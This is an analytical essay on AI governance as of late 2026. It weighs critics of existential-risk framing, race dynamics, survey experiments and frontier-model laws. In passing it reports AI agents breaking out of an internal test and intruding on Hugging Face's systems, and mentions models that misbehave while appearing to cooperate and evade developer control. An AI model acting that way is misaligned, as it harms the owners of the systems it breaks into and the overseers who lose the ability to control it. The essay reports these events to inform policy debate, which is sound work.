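Lawmakers can't wait until somebody is an expert on all five steps. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, advises them to stop treating AI as one thing, and even rejects "AI" as a name for what governments should govern. In his view, what people call AI is a worldwide digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software, not a new technology with its own problems.

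In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Mueller applies this argument to policy. The AI ecosystem has many applications, and most already come under some body of law. Copyright law covers a company that copies novels to train a model, medicines rules cover a program that helps choose drugs, traffic law covers self-driving cars, and grid rules cover software that balances a power grid. Mueller concludes that a government that licenses frontier models or controls computing power is regulating the wrong thing.

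He illustrates the point with weather control. Suppose engineers put an AI in charge of a region's rainfall. It would need aircraft to seed the clouds and permission to fly them, and somebody would have to decide whose fields got the rain. A licence for the AI model would add very little, because the same problems would arise if a committee of meteorologists ran the programme, and some law already covers them. American operators have had to report weather modification to the federal government since the 1970s, and a 1977 treaty bans using changes to the environment as a weapon.

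The example works because someone sets out to control the weather and has to ask for the aircraft, but it works less well for a danger nobody planned. If a model built to write software broke into an airline's computers, its makers would have had no reason to apply for a weather permit beforehand. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which no medicines agency or traffic authority had reason to inspect. Laws against hacking applied, but only after the damage was done.

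### One model, several uses

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model. A hospital uses it to suggest doses, a bank to assess loans, and a criminal to break into networks. The company also runs the next version on its own computers before anyone outside has seen it.

| Use | Rules for applications | Rules for models |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doses | A regulator tests the whole product on realistic patients | The developer can't know every hospital's patients |
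| Bank loans | A supervisor checks refusals, and customers can appeal | The developer can correct a shared bias once for all banks |
| Hacking | Police pursue the criminal afterwards | The developer tests for the ability and limits access beforehand |
| The developer's own tests | No sector's regulator is responsible | Inspectors can check safeguards before release |

For the hospital and the bank, Mueller is largely right. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that developers of general models can't foresee every setting in which customers will use them, so developers couldn't comply with a law that made them responsible for all the resulting risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor add that rules for whole sectors can be clumsy too. If a law called all of insurance "high-risk", software that merely reads scanned forms would face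 the same burden as software that refuses claims.

Rules for applications are weakest in the last two rows of the table, because the criminal isn't a regulated institution like a hospital or bank, and people outside the company may not know that the tests are happening.

A flaw in the model itself is also hard for separate regulators to deal with. Suppose ten of them each examine a different product built on the same model, and each has an independent 30% chance of finding a hidden flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is about 97%. But on average only three will, and if each can correct only the product it examined, seven products will keep the flaw. Requiring regulators to tell the developer and one another about flaws they find would solve most of this problem with little effort, provided the developer then had to fix the model.

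### Does fear excuse the people in charge?

Mueller also thinks that fear of AGI lets human decision-makers avoid blame. If people say that an AI "escaped", they may forget to ask whose decisions allowed it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alarm. Newport calls the experiments negligent and compares them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate, hoping that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge.

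The AI Now Institute, an American research group that criticises the power of technology companies, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that AGI has come to seem inevitable, which gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate because he thought people were too badly organised to solve climate change and that AGI had a better chance.

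The idea that AI is dangerous has been abused to excuse people from responsibility for it. But people who keep something they believe is dangerous are usually held more responsible for it. A tiger's owner can't excuse an attack by saying that tigers are fierce, and in many countries is liable even without having been careless. Coxon and Hubinger both thought AI might kill everyone, and both used that belief to criticise the companies building it. Whether fear of AI excuses anyone depends on whether the law makes a particular person responsible for what the AI does.

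### Does it feed a race?

Mueller also argues that fear of AGI drives states to race one another. AI Now likewise argues that warnings of extinction make AI seem all-powerful, which encourages the United States to keep it from China and has led to increasingly aggressive export controls.

However, states will race to develop AI even if they don't fear extinction. AI Now's own historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. The administration wanted new military capabilities and business opportunities, and it was anxious about Japan.

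The fear that a rival will win the AI race is different from the fear that nobody will stay in control of AI. Suppose two states can race, and the winner gains 10 while the loser loses 10. Leaving disasters aside, if both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each averages 0. But if either races, there is also some chance of a disaster in which both lose 100 and neither wins.

| Chance of disaster | What the rival does | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
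|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Holds back | 7.8 | 0 |
| 2% | Races | −2 | −11.8 |
| 20% | Holds back | −12 | 0 |
| 20% | Races | −20 | −28 |

If the risk of losing control of the AI is 2%, a state should race whatever its rival does. If the risk is 20%, it should race only if its rival is racing, so an agreement to hold back could last. With these payoffs, the state's best choice changes at about 9%. A shared fear of losing control can therefore make a race easier to stop, while the belief that the winner will control the AI makes it harder.

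The table also shows why a frightened state may race anyway. If its rival won't stop, holding back may not prevent the disaster and only gives up the chance of winning. An agreement would need a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Large data centres are among the few things inspectors could look for, so a treaty might depend on the controls on computing power that Mueller rejects.

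### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The best-known complaint about priorities appeared in a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The *Washington Post* published a similarly dismissive article a week later, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the editorial.

Swoboda and colleagues turn the complaint into a testable argument. In their version, talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is doing now because it has four effects: it increases hype and investment, gives technology executives who favour self-regulation a dominant role in policy discussions, leads companies to steer attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

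Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws investment to AI, gives technology executives political influence and distracts politicians from present harms. The main reply is that something else may be the cause. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this at least as well. Technology executives had political influence long before anyone asked them about extinction. Politicians have also acted on present harms. For example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophes caused by the largest models.

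Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, and it takes up time that engineers could spend on prevention. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper isn't the work of neutral outsiders, but its examples are matters of public record.

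*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

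People who read headlines about extinction became more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment they became slightly more inclined to think AI could cause such harms. Whatever they had read, people thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones.

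In the second experiment, however, reading about extinction lowered people's rating of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed the usual standard of significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. That correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing 69 nonexistent effects at the usual 5% standard would produce three or four false positives on average. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

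This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one problem must mean worrying less about another. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, since people answered soon after reading a few headlines. It also doesn't measure what happens in a legislature, where members can worry about two problems at once and still have time for a hearing on only one.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children mobilised them most. If warnings of extinction leave most people unmoved, they can't distract the public much, but a campaign that relies on them may achieve little. The test came before September 2026, when Coxon's resignation brought the subject to a huge audience, so the result may no longer hold.

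AI Now makes a subtler version of the complaint, which none of these experiments tests. It argues that the debate has narrowed to whether AI should go faster or slower, which gives less say to people with other expertise, such as nurses who know what happens when a hospital adopts a new system. In a poll that Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites, 77% of AI experts preferred prioritizing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This supports inviting more people to the hearing, which doesn't require anyone to stop discussing extinction.

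### Is human weakness the real problem?

Other critics say that AI is dangerous only in combination with people's carelessness, greed or malice. On this view, governments should deal with those failings and leave takeover scenarios alone. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument like this:

1. AI could threaten humanity's existence only through some human failing.
2. So people can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant failings.
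3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Good reasons to prevent failings may not remove the need to prepare for their consequences, just as a town that teaches people not to smoke in bed may still need a fire brigade. People may also have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter.

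The first premise is either doubtful or empty. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work independently and carefully, but whose results are dangerous when somebody combines them. A defender can count the failure to foresee the combination as a human failing, but by that standard every technological accident comes from human failings, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

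People may also have failings that they can't overcome in time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun, both among the leading experts in the field, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

The Hugging Face breach partly supports the critics, since many of the mistakes were ordinary and a more careful company would have avoided them. But companies also have to know what to guard against. A tool that monitors a model's written reasoning is useful partly because researchers had already considered how a model might misbehave while appearing to cooperate.

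### Critics who want different laws

The critics disagree about policy, probably because they reject different steps of the five-step argument. Mueller would rely mostly on the rules for each sector. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which is society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI through policies such as licences, export controls and bans on models that anyone can download.

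Their case against nonproliferation is mostly practical. In the May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while AI has no equivalent bottleneck and the main techniques are public. They think restrictions can keep an ability out of general use for a few months at most. If a country relied on them and somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, it would have no other defences.

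Resilience means blocking the later steps of an attack. To use a biological weapon, a terrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether the instructions came from an AI or a textbook. They can also help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this takes patient work by many agencies, which the American government hasn't been very good at.

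They also object on principle, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection has some force against a law that makes sense only if superintelligence is coming, but less against rules on hacking, where the danger no longer depends on a controversial forecast.

The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023) argues in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* that a rule against one method would only push researchers to another, because many methods can achieve the same result. Since any method can in principle run on ordinary computers, he concludes that effective regulation would mean surveillance of everybody's phones and laptops. He would ban attempts to regulate large models but still allow rules for products according to their purpose, such as credit scoring or cancer diagnosis.

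For now, a government can find the companies that train frontier models without monitoring people's personal devices, because training takes far more computing power than any one of those devices has. California's law on frontier models, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A fast laptop performs perhaps 10^13 a second, so it would need more than 300,000 years to train such a model. A million laptops could do it in about four months if they worked together perfectly.

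Togelius's worry becomes more serious with time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after ten years one laptop could train a model with that ability in just over five years. A fixed threshold would still catch the newest models, but it would no longer keep an older model's dangerous abilities out of private hands. To do that, a government would have to keep lowering the threshold, which is the path to surveillance that he fears.

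The AI Now Institute (2025) objects to who owns the technology and calls for antitrust enforcement, more power for workers and regulatory guardrails. Togelius agrees with AI Now that fear of extinction helps big companies, but he would get rid of rules on large models, while AI Now would put the companies under tighter control.

Newport's position on regulation is the closest to that of the people he criticises. He denies that OpenAI and Anthropic can build a superintelligence, but thinks trying to makes them reckless. He no longer expects them to reform themselves, so he wants somebody to intervene, and someone who expected extinction could support the same intervention. He adds that slowing these two companies wouldn't stop progress in other kinds of AI.

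People who reject the existential threat can still differ over whether to regulate the leading AI companies. Togelius and Newport both reject it, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much harm ordinary AI research can do and whether companies can be trusted with it.

### The law in December 2026

By late 2026, the European Union and several American states had rules for both AI models and their uses. The table covers the main duties of developers of the most capable models.

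| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Strictest duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties on large developers | Similar to California's |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
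| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a licence before release, though the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. The EU's act also regulates particular uses, such as hiring and credit, so it combines the two approaches that Mueller treats as rivals. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models have lighter duties, including documenting the model, respecting copyright and publishing a summary of the training data.

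Lawmakers have also taken loss of control seriously enough to legislate on it. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage. The state also requires large developers to assess the risks of using models inside the company, where the worst incidents of 2026 took place. It is hard to see which of Mueller's sector regulators would have covered that internal use.

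Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says his company supported the laws in California and New York, and a similar one in Illinois, because they make developers disclose their tests and report serious incidents. He argues that early legislation might otherwise have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers, and that lawmakers could use the evidence from disclosure to write more precise rules. Such a law is useful to both sides of the argument, because a critic who thinks the danger is imaginary should expect the reports to show little evidence of it.

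Federal policy has relied more on requests. In the spring of 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently because of its hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the government had no specific authority to block a model's deployment. In June, an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

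At the end of September, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Mueller had complained that "AI" was a misleading label, but he is very unlikely to have wanted this replacement. The new name didn't bring strict new rules. The White House announced an accord with the industry at the same time, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

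Congress has considered stronger measures, but had passed none of the following by early December:

- A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI.
- Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
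- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence in September, which the newsletter *AI #185* thought no longer so crazy to imagine passing.

California and New York have binding rules on AI, while federal rules are mostly voluntary. If Congress overrode the state laws without making the federal rules binding, developers could lose their clearest duty to report an accident.

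### What each approach costs if it is wrong

Lawmakers have to choose without knowing whether the existential threat is real, so it helps to compare the price of each mistake.

| Approach | Main cost if the threat is real | Main cost if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sector rules alone (Mueller) | Nobody checks a dangerous model outside a regulated use | Gaps between regulators |
| Resilience with open models (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Dangerous models spread and nobody can recall them | Public money, much of it useful anyway |
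| No rules on large models (Togelius) | No legal way to stop a dangerous model | Less warning of hacking and other ordinary harm |
| Curbs on company power (AI Now) | Possibly more developers to watch | Some large projects become harder to finance |
| Intervention against leading companies (Newport) | Rivals elsewhere may carry on | Useful products arrive later |
| Licences for frontier models | Delay may be too short to help | Less competition and more state control over research |

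The usual method is to weigh each possible harm and benefit by its probability. Suppose licensing would do society 1 unit of net harm if there were no threat and bring a net benefit of 49 if there were. It would be worth having if the chance of the threat were above 2%, or above 10% if the benefit were only 9. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI because experts' estimates fall on both sides of these figures and nobody knows the harms or benefits well either. They prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if their own view of AI is wrong.

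"AI as Normal Technology" sorts resilience policies into four groups and considers the first three worthwhile however AI develops. The first protects institutions such as the free press. The second builds knowledge through more research on risks, greater transparency from developers and more technical expertise in government. The third includes early-warning systems, incident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. The fourth, which includes releasing open models and encouraging competition, would help with ordinary risks but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing these policies too, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

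Some measures, such as incident reporting, are worthwhile whether or not AI poses an existential threat. A report about agents breaking out of a test helps the next company secure its network, and if the threat is real, it may also be one of the few warnings people get. Screening DNA orders and improving hospitals' computer security are also worthwhile as protection against human criminals. Togelius would still object to any duty that applied only to large models, so not every critic would accept all of these measures.

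These measures impose little burden partly because they don't stop anyone. Even a perfect report about a dangerous model is of little use if no official can act on it, and the White House had to ask Anthropic to cooperate voluntarily. Congress could give the government a standby power to halt a model, which would burden companies little until someone used it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such powers would keep growing, and challenge supporters to say where they would stop. Congress could respond by specifying in law which test results trigger the power, letting the company appeal to a court, and setting a date when the power expires. Choosing the test results would be the hard part, since METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds.
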